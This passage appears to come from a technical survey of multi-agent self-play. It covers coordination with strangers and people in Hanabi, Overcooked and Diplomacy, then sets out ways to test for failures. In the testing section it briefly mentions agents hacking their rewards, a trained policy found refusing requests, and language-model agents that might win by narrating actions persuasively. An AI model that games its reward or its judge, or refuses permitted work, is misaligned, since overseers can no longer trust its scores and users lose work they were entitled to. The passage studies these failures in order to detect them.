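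Agents that train together can give a hint any meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as a request to play the second card.

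The experiment used four training methods, with 12 agents per method that varied in network design and starting point. Each pair played 10,000 games. The base method was SAD, a leading self-play algorithm for Hanabi. Some agents also had to predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Other-play shuffled the card colours.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
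|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so they don't show that SAD agents from different runs can hardly play together. The extra task raised the cross-play score more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

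Shuffling the colours only prevents conventions that depend on which colour is which. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well after a shuffle. Other-play doesn't settle whether agents adopt this convention, just as it doesn't settle the choice between repeating and switching.

Twenty members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. Different people played each deck with the two bots, and the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. In an earlier study, a bot hand-coded to play well with people averaged about 15.

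Hu and colleagues picked the self-play bot for its high cross-play score, which was 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. They consider a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people, but this bot's results suggest that it isn't sufficient.

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on a large collection of human games. They keep the stand-ins on a hosted test system so that nobody can train an agent against copies of them. They released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little human data. How well such a test predicts results with people depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble them. In earlier cooking experiments, people adapted to their partners in ways that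 a stand-in did not.

### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why other people's mistakes matter more in cooperation than in competition. In their competitive example, the agent chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent chooses the branch that gives both players 8 points with a perfect partner. When the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

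The researchers tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. Some agents trained by self-play or in a population of agents, without any human data. For comparison, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and trained an agent to work with that network.

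When the partner was a second imitator, trained on separate recordings, the self-play agents did far worse than with copies of themselves. The agent that had trained with a human imitator did much better. Sixty people then each played five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant ($p\le 0.01$), but smaller than when the partner was the imitator.

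The failures came from habits that had worked in training. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It stood waiting for its human partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected movement in one direction for each part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around such habits, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the gap was smaller with people than with the imitator, which could not adapt.

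The imitator's play was also more random than a trained agent's, so it may have helped by creating more varied situations rather than by resembling people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Partners with different habits and skills

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether varied partners are enough. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

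1. Train 32 self-play agents from different random starting points. Save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 copies and train a new agent to work well with all of them.

The different starting points lead to different conventions, and the early copies act like unskilled partners. The copies are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

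The researchers tested the method with three groups of held-out partners and also tried it without the early copies. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode:

| Held-out partners | Full method | No early copies | No early copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

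Training with partners of different skill levels helped most. Varying the partners' networks recovered part of the loss when the early copies were missing, but did not improve the full method. The result in the last row is the least surprising, because the full method also trains with untrained partners.

Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute episodes with agents from every method. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups on average ($p<0.001$ against each alternative), and people preferred it to all the other agents, including one trained with a human imitator, as in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues. The fictitious co-play agent also split its work almost equally between the two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

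This is good evidence that an agent can learn to cook with people without human data. It is weaker evidence that varied partners are better than human data, because the imitator had learned from only about a third as much human play per kitchen as the one in the earlier study. The agent trained with that imitator also had no other partner, while the fictitious co-play agent had 96. A fairer comparison would use many different imitators.

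*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also supports training for variety. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent, CoMeDi, was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people get with an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant ($p=0.045$). The paper attributes the result partly to CoMeDi having found several conventions that people use.

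### A partner who prefers tomatoes

People can also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) made Overcooked harder by adding kitchens with orders for both onion and tomato soup. In one example, a person wanted to cook only with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference, and the pair made mixed soups that were worth nothing.

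The likely reason is that all the agent's training partners had learned from the same reward, so none of them would collect tomatoes out of personal preference. More random starting points would probably not have helped. This is one example rather than a measured failure rate, but Strouse and colleagues similarly warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

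### Many environments instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) takes this approach with ordinary self-play across many environments. It reports that the resulting agents cooperated with people and with other leading agents, and worked in environments they had never seen. It concludes that this challenges the common view that self-play is not enough for cooperation with strangers.

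Training in many kitchens makes sense as a way to discourage conventions that depend on a particular layout. "Always go clockwise" is useless in a kitchen without a ring, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as getting out of the way. But "keep left" and "keep right" both work in any kitchen where two cooks can pass each other, so varying the kitchen gives the agent no reason to prefer the rule that its next partner follows.

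### Seven players and no talking

Conventions also matter when players are rivals. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and winning without some cooperation is almost impossible. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer each other's plans from their moves.

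Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction to reduce the effect of chance. But an opponent trained to beat DORA won about 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each scores about 14.3% on average. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

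| Single agent | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Any outsider among six identical agents is at a disadvantage, because the six are used to each other's plans. The disadvantage isn't always decisive, since the agent that started from human play did very well among six SearchBots. DORA did badly even among agents that had trained by the same method, which suggests that separate runs reached different equilibria. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two players who both want to attack the same neighbour can fail because each expects the other to lead.

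### Staying close to human play

The agent that started from human play did best when the researchers stopped its training early and kept using the original human-like policy to suggest moves in training games. Without such limits, self-play moved agents away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised that movement throughout training. Each player maximises

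$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates people, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy is from it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' policies stay fixed and action $a$ has an expected score of $Q(a)$, the best policy chooses $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

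Suppose people choose move A, worth 0.5, 90% of the time and move B, worth 0.6, 10% of the time. The player chooses B 23% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. A large penalty therefore produces human-like play with somewhat fewer mistakes, while a small one lets the player take almost any improvement.

The Diplodocus agent models players as having a mixture of large and small penalties, but uses a small one to choose its own moves. It can therefore predict human-like behaviour from others while playing more strongly itself.

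The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a smaller penalty for some players | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to imitators of human play | 23% |
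| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points. Both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, which scored slightly below an even share. The lead over BRBot could be chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues say. They also don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Since BRBot also learned from human games, the tournament is stronger evidence for using human data than for Diplodocus's way of using it.

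### The Ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so the best offer to such a player is the smallest possible one. In an appendix to their paper on training with self-made software bugs, Wei and colleagues use this game to argue against relying on self-play for cooperation with people, who also care about fairness and pride.

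Suppose an agent proposes how to split 10 coins with a partner, and both get nothing if the partner refuses. By playing against copies of itself, the agent has learned to offer 1 coin and keep 9. If 70% of people refuse that offer, the agent earns 2.7 coins on average when playing with people. It would earn 5 by offering half if everyone accepted that split.

Self-play can also settle on an offer above the minimum. If the second player refuses anything below 4 coins and the first offers 4, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But the rules contain no information about which offers people accept, so self-play would reach a fair offer only by luck. Other-play wouldn't help, since shuffling labels provides no information about what people consider fair.

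Wei and colleagues make a similar argument about language. Agents that communicate in a game could use many codes, some of them more efficient for that game than English. They expect that long self-play would pull even a fluent language model away from ordinary language, much as closed engineering teams come to write in acronyms that outsiders can't follow. They therefore advise against using self-play to improve a model's language unless training also keeps using current human language. They support the argument with analogies and earlier work on simple agents, but don't test it on their own model.

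### Is variety enough?

Varied partners can prepare an agent for people only if some of those partners behave roughly as people do. In a small kitchen this is likely, because there are few sensible ways to share the work. Suppose self-play is equally likely to settle on any of $m$ conventions, and people use one of them. The chance that none of 32 independent runs finds it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{32}$$

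This probability is less than one in a billion with two conventions, 3% with 10, and 72% with 100. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners. Hu and colleagues had already trained a population of agents together in Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

Even a very large population would not help much if self-play never produced the human behaviour. A preference for tomatoes, the refusal of an unfair offer and the English language all depend on facts about people that the rules of the game don't contain. An agent can get these facts only from human data or from a designer who builds them in by hand.

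The results in Overcooked and Diplomacy are therefore compatible. Training with varied partners worked in Overcooked kitchens where people wanted what the reward measured and had few ways to get it. Human data made a large difference in Diplomacy, which has far more possible plans.

A small amount of human data can be enough. Carroll and colleagues recorded only 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen and trained their imitator on half of them, yet this produced a better partner for people than self-play did.

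## Testing for these failures

In Hanabi, some agents could play with strangers and others hardly could, yet their self-play scores were almost the same. The training score can also stay high when an agent hacks its reward or has exploitable weaknesses. Designers therefore need separate tests to find these failures, and no single test finds them all.

### Elo ratings and copies

Agents that play one another usually get Elo ratings. If two agents have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted chance that agent $i$ wins is

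$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

After each game, the winner's rating rises by $\eta(1-\hat p)$ points and the loser's falls by the same amount, where $\hat p$ is the winner's predicted chance of winning and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. With $\eta=32$, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points, and a win predicted at 90% adds about 3. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle once each agent's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, match its actual wins. Very different tables of results can therefore produce the same ratings.

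Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70% of theirs, and C beats A in 70% of theirs. Each agent wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% win rate for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose someone enters a second copy of C, and every pair plays equally often:

| Agent | Wins with one C | Rating | Wins with two Cs | Rating |
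|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 43% | −35 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 57% | +35 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Elo now gives B a 60% chance of beating A, although A still wins 70% of their games. With enough copies of C, the prediction approaches 84%. A developer could deliberately inflate an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats. The same inflation can happen by accident, because a self-play run often saves dozens of nearly identical versions.

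The problem with cycles also occurs in real results. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaGo, one with only its value network and one with only its policy network, with Zen, another Go program. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. A variant of Elo that gives each agent two extra numbers to describe cycles got all three right, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that this variant can also be manipulated by adding copies of agents.

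### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to deal with copies. Imagine two managers who each pick an agent, possibly at random, and then have their agents play. A manager's payoff is the log-odds of winning, which is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ for an agent that wins 70% of the time. If $w_j$ is the equilibrium probability of picking agent $j$ in this zero-sum game, then agent $i$'s rating is

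$$n_i=\sum_j w_j\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the actual chance that $i$ beats $j$.

With A, B and C, the managers pick each agent a third of the time. B's rating is $\tfrac13(-0.85)+\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac13(0.85)=0$, and the others also get 0. If a second copy of C is added, the two copies share C's third. Any split between them is an equilibrium, so the method uses the most even one, which gives each copy a sixth. All the ratings correctly stay at 0. B gains nothing from the extra copy because its advantage over the two copies still has a total weight of one third.

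A drawback of the method is that if one agent wins more than half its games against every other agent, it gets all the weight, and the ratings depend only on results against it. Small changes in results can therefore change the ratings a lot. Suppose X beats Y 82% of the time and Y beats Z 82% of the time. If Z wins slightly more than half its games against X, all three are rated 0. If Z wins slightly less than half, Y's rating drops to about −1.5, although Y's own results are the same.

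*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that when Nash averaging compares agents across tasks, the result may also depend on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data, and that users can't give more weight to the tasks they care about. Nash averaging is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating that works for games in general and isn't affected by copies.

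Even a perfect rating covers only the opponents in the pool. KataGo would have topped any pool that lacked an attacker trained against it.

### Measuring exploitability

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a policy by going through every possible line of play. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes about 30 microseconds for a stored policy in Leduc poker. It is barely feasible for heads-up limit hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points.

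Exact figures from Leduc poker show that an ordinary match can miss most of an agent's weakness. Timbers and colleagues had a nearly perfect player face an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm, and the player won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

For larger poker games, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, which looks only one action ahead. It needs access to the bot's strategy, so that it can ask what the bot would do with any hand:

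1. List the 1,326 pairs of cards that the bot might hold, and give each possible pair the same probability.
2. After each action by the bot, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the bot would act that way with it, then rescale. If strong and weak hands were equally likely, and the bot raises with 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, then a raise makes a strong hand 80% likely.
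3. For each possible bet, calculate the expected winnings, allowing for the chance that the bot folds and assuming no further betting.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is above zero.

The top three bots in the 2016 computer poker competition were within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed bots and two older ones. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to an opponent using local best response, whereas folding every hand would have lost only 0.75. The third-placed bot was less exploitable than the second-placed bot.

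The attacker's settings greatly affected the results. One of the older bots lost 0.62 big blinds per hand when the attacker could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start, but 5.06 when the attacker only called in the first two betting rounds and used the same bet sizes afterwards. Local best response is greedy, and betting too early had ended hands before it gathered much information about the bot's cards.

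One poker bot tracked its cards exactly but had considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response attacked it using only those sizes, the attacker lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the bot was safe. But a full best response with the same sizes would have won 0.09 big blinds per hand, and local best response won 2.40 when it could use all 56 sizes in the last two rounds.

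Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rules of thumb with learning. Their method freezes the agent and trains an attacker that searches ahead, guided by a neural network. The table compares it with local best response on simple bots in Texas hold'em, in big blinds per hand added over the two seats:

| Bot | Exact best response | Local best response | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
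| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Local best response does well against the bot that always calls because it assumes no further betting, which suits that bot perfectly. The learned attacker does much better than local best response against random play. No legal attacker can win more on average than the best response, so a tester can run several attackers and keep the highest result, with enough games to rule out luck.

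Learned attackers take a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, one took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation. In chess and Go, it needed 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

### When the exploiter fails

The chess attacker beat a version of the agent saved after 50,000 training updates, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker, which started with random weights, never won a game to learn from, so they don't take its failure as proof that the later versions were robust. The attackers that beat KataGo avoided this lack of wins by training against its early versions first.

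An attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, so a trained exploiter's failure to beat an agent is little evidence of robustness unless the report also gives the exploiter's design, its access to the agent and how long it trained.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) does give these details for Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by self-play. In the three-player version, each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns raising a bid on how many times one digit appears across all the hands, such as "four 2s", until the others challenge. The bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one to each if it is wrong.

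The researchers froze Solly and trained a separate attacker for each seat, with two copies of Solly in the other seats. Each attacker had a small network and trained for a million steps. A player could average at most 2 units per round, by winning every round with a bid. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against much later versions.

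Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly became harder to exploit, and they describe the scores as a lower bound. An attacker network with four times as many units per layer did no better, so the attacker's size was probably not what limited it. They don't report a longer training run, which would be a more direct check. Some of the fall in scores could come from the attacker's limits, since an attacker with a fixed training budget finds fewer of a better player's weaknesses. Two different opponents working together might also win more from Solly than one attacker can.

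### Held-out co-players in Melting Pot

An attacker tests the worst case, but a designer also wants to know how the agent performs with ordinary agents it didn't meet in training. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) uses the basic form of this test, with two non-overlapping sets of ready-made opponents. The agent trains against opponents from one set, and its test score is its average return against the other.

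Melting Pot, a collection of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, tests agents with unfamiliar ones on a large scale. It calls the physical environment a substrate, the agents under test the focal population, and the unfamiliar agents the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population. Developers may train their agents on the substrate, but those agents must not meet the background population before the test. The score is the average return per focal agent.

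In the substrate Clean Up, players are rewarded for eating apples, which grow only while somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning itself earns no reward. The background agents in a scenario might clean only when others do, so a focal population that has learned to rely on one dedicated cleaner could fail if that cleaner isn't in the group. The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

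*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, which its designers built quickly by using reinforcement learning to reduce the work. There are now more than 250. Many of the strangers are therefore trained agents, and a good score with them doesn't guarantee a good score with people. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) says the tests assume agents already know the substrate. This isolates the effect of new co-players but leaves a change of regime untested.

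### A contest that a hand-written program won

A 2023 contest used four substrates, with up to 16 agents at a time, according to AIcrowd, which ran it. The organisers' paper, *Melting Pot Contest*, reports that the contest attracted over 600 participants and that several entries beat the existing baselines. The final round used 51 held-out scenarios, and most entries played 80 episodes of each.

The winning entry was a hand-written policy for these particular substrates. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, investigated whether high scores reflected an ability to cooperate. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels to model an entry's score in scenario $i$:

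$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\bigl[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\bigr]$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario requires skill $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability at that skill, and $\rho$ is its base success rate when a skill isn't required. Suppose $\rho=0.95$ and the entry has an ability of 0.5 at two skills. Its expected score is $0.95^7=0.70$ in a scenario that requires neither, and $0.95^5\times0.5^2=0.19$ in one that requires both.

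Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, a high base rate could also mean that an agent is good at the game. They also kept only labels that went with lower scores, and compared only entries that their model predicted reasonably well. The winning program is more direct evidence that a high score doesn't require a general ability to learn cooperation. Winning with a policy written for four known substrates would have been much harder if the test had used new substrates as well as new co-players.

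### Selection, seeds and sample size

A held-out test stops being held out once it influences the choice of agent. Suppose a designer saves 20 versions of an agent, each with a true win rate of 50% against the held-out opponents. If she tests each version in 100 games and reports the best result, that result will average about 59% through luck alone. To avoid this, she needs one group of co-players for training, another for choosing between versions, and a third for a single final test. Repeated submissions to a contest can cause the same problem if entrants see their scores on the final test.

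The groups also need to differ in more than name, unlike AlphaExploitem's training and held-out poker opponents.

The number of training runs matters as well as the number of games. A training run's seed is the number that sets its random choices, including the network's starting weights. Suppose five runs of the same method, with different seeds, win 80%, 75%, 78%, 30% and 77% of their games with strangers. Playing 10,000 games with the first agent would measure its win rate very precisely, but not the risk that a run produces an agent as weak as the fourth. The average over the runs is 68%, with a standard error of nearly 10 points.

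*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses ten seeds for a laser-tag game and five for car racing. The agents train on generated arenas and tracks, then are tested in a new regime, on arenas designed by people and on Formula 1 tracks. Five seeds are enough to compare averages if the differences are large, but not to rule out an occasional bad run. If all five runs succeed, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45%.

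That figure comes from a formula that also applies to games. If an agent loses none of $n$ independent games, the highest loss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 games without a loss, the true loss rate could still be about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 games without a loss. If the agent and its opponent both play deterministically, all 300 games may be the same game, which counts as one. The limit also applies only to opponents like those in the test.

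Tests against human players often have small samples. In the three-player game, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands against experienced human players, with a standard error of 0.15. Dewey and colleagues report that this doesn't differ significantly from zero ($p=0.27$). The result is consistent with Solly being better than these players, equal to them or slightly worse. If Solly's true advantage is 0.17 units per hand, the average would need around 300 hands to be two standard errors above zero.

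### Searching for bad situations

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. Samvelyan's thesis describes MADRID, a method that searches for them in a football video game. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps a collection of starting situations for each. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take a situation from the collection and change it slightly.
2. Let the agent play it, and let another policy play it for comparison.
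3. Keep the new situation if the agent falls further behind the other policy than in the one already stored for that cell.

MADRID maps where the agent plays badly by comparing it with other policies. The comparison matters because failing in a situation that nobody could win isn't evidence of a fault. MADRID would miss a mistake that all the comparison policies also make.

### Checking the reward

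None of these tests reliably finds reward hacking, because most of them use the same reward or win count as training. To look for it, a designer can record the reward throughout training alongside a second measure of success that training never uses, such as the number of toys off the floor in the playroom with two robots. If the reward keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls, the agents may be hacking the reward.

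Zhou's hidden check on self-judged answers worked this way, as did the comparison between agreement and correctness in the proposer-solver experiments. A second measure can have the same flaw as the reward, and a second language-model judge often does. If the designer keeps adjusting the training until the second measure looks good, she has started to optimise that measure and needs another.

Testers should also watch or read complete episodes. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of episodes, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. They should review the highest-reward episodes separately, since reward hacking is likely to be most common there. Liu and colleagues discovered that their policy was refusing requests when they read its answers.

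Looking at episodes can also change how we interpret a score. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker learned to beat their agent no matter how much the agent searched. The final board positions showed that the attacker won because of how dead stones were scored, as in the pass attack on KataGo. Judged by win rate alone, the agent would have looked far worse at Go than it was.

Reading also has limits, because a person may miss a rare behaviour or fail to recognise a mistake by an agent that plays better than she does.

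### Language models among strangers

Concordia is an environment for testing language-model agents in groups, and resembles a text-based tabletop role-playing game. Its 2024 contest asked entrants to build agents that cooperate in groups that include strangers. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) states that the tests used social situations that entrants had not seen during development. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes the aim as measuring whether an agent can find opportunities for mutual gain across varied partners and contexts.

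Concordia holds out both the partners and the situations, so it is a broader test than the Melting Pot contest, which used four known substrates. However, a low score is harder to explain. Language models also create the world the agents act in, so an agent could in principle do well by describing its actions persuasively. The outcomes therefore need the same checks as any other reward.

Other tests use a single opponent. Dewey and colleagues had two 2025 OpenAI models each play 1,000 hands of two-player Liar's Poker against Solly. GPT-4.1 won 40% of its hands and o3, a reasoning model, won 45%. GPT-4.1 never used the option to raise its own bid after a challenge, and both models generally assumed that nobody bluffs. Such a match shows how well a general model plays against one specialist, but not how well it would play against a different style.

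An arena that ranks language models only by their games against each other has no held-out opponents. Its ratings depend on which models take part, so several close relatives of one model can shift them, as the copies of C do. Developers could also train later models on any games the arena publishes. To test for distribution shift, the arena would need private opponents that it replaces regularly.

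### Which test finds which failure

| Test | Reward hacking | Exploitable weakness | Unfamiliar co-players | New regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings within a pool | No | Only if a pool member exploits it | Only if the pool includes strangers | No |
| Trained exploiter | Only loopholes that help it win | Yes, but gives only a lower bound | Hostile ones only | No |
| Cross-play between training runs | No | Rarely | Yes, for private conventions | No |
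| Held-out co-players | No | Rarely | Yes, if they resemble those met in use | No |
| Held-out maps or rules | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Yes, for the changes tested |
| Search for bad situations | Rarely | Yes, if a comparison policy does better | No | Partly |
| Second measure | Yes, unless it shares the reward's fault | No | No | No |
| Reading episodes | Yes, if common and easy to recognise | Sometimes | Helps explain failures | Helps explain failures |

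### A protocol for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels through a warehouse. It learns by self-play with copies of itself, and earns a point for each parcel it puts down at a packing station, minus a penalty for collisions. The company wants the right parcels to arrive on time. It plans to sell the robot to warehouses that also use other makers' robots. It could test the robot like this:

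1. Before training, write down the objective and the results that count as a pass. Set aside four co-players and one warehouse layout for choosing between versions, and eight other co-players and two other layouts for the final test. The eight should include other makers' robots and imitators of human cart drivers.
2. Train ten robots from different seeds. Choose the settings and the saved versions using only the material set aside for that purpose.
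3. Compare the reward with a separate count of correct parcels, taken by a scanner at the packing stations. Watch 60 random episodes and the 20 with the highest reward. If robots are putting down and picking up the same parcel for points, correct the reward and retrain.
4. Pair robots from different runs. If they get in each other's way far more than robots from the same run do, they have probably learned private conventions.
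5. Change the co-players and the layout separately, then together, still using the material from step 2.
6. Freeze the robot and train several attackers to obstruct it, using only movements that a real robot could make. Give them 1%, 5% and 20% of the robot's own training compute, and start some of them against its early versions. Run the same attackers against a robot with a known weakness. If they can't find that weakness, their failure against the real robot is worthless as evidence.
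7. Run the final test once, on all ten robots, and report each result separately.

Step 5 might give these averages for correct parcels per robot per hour:

| Co-players | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the robot | 40 | 38 |
| Other makers' robots | 31 | 22 |

Introducing the new co-players alone reduces throughput by 9 parcels an hour, and changing the layout alone reduces it by 2, but making both changes reduces it by 18. A company that had tested each change separately might have expected a combined loss of about 11. Recordings could show why the loss is larger. Perhaps the new layout has narrow aisles where one robot has to reverse, and each make of robot waits for the other to do it.

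The company could then train the robot with more varied partners in narrow aisles. If it makes a change like this after the final test, it needs new co-players and layouts for the next test, because the old results have influenced the design. It also needs to train new attackers against the changed robot.
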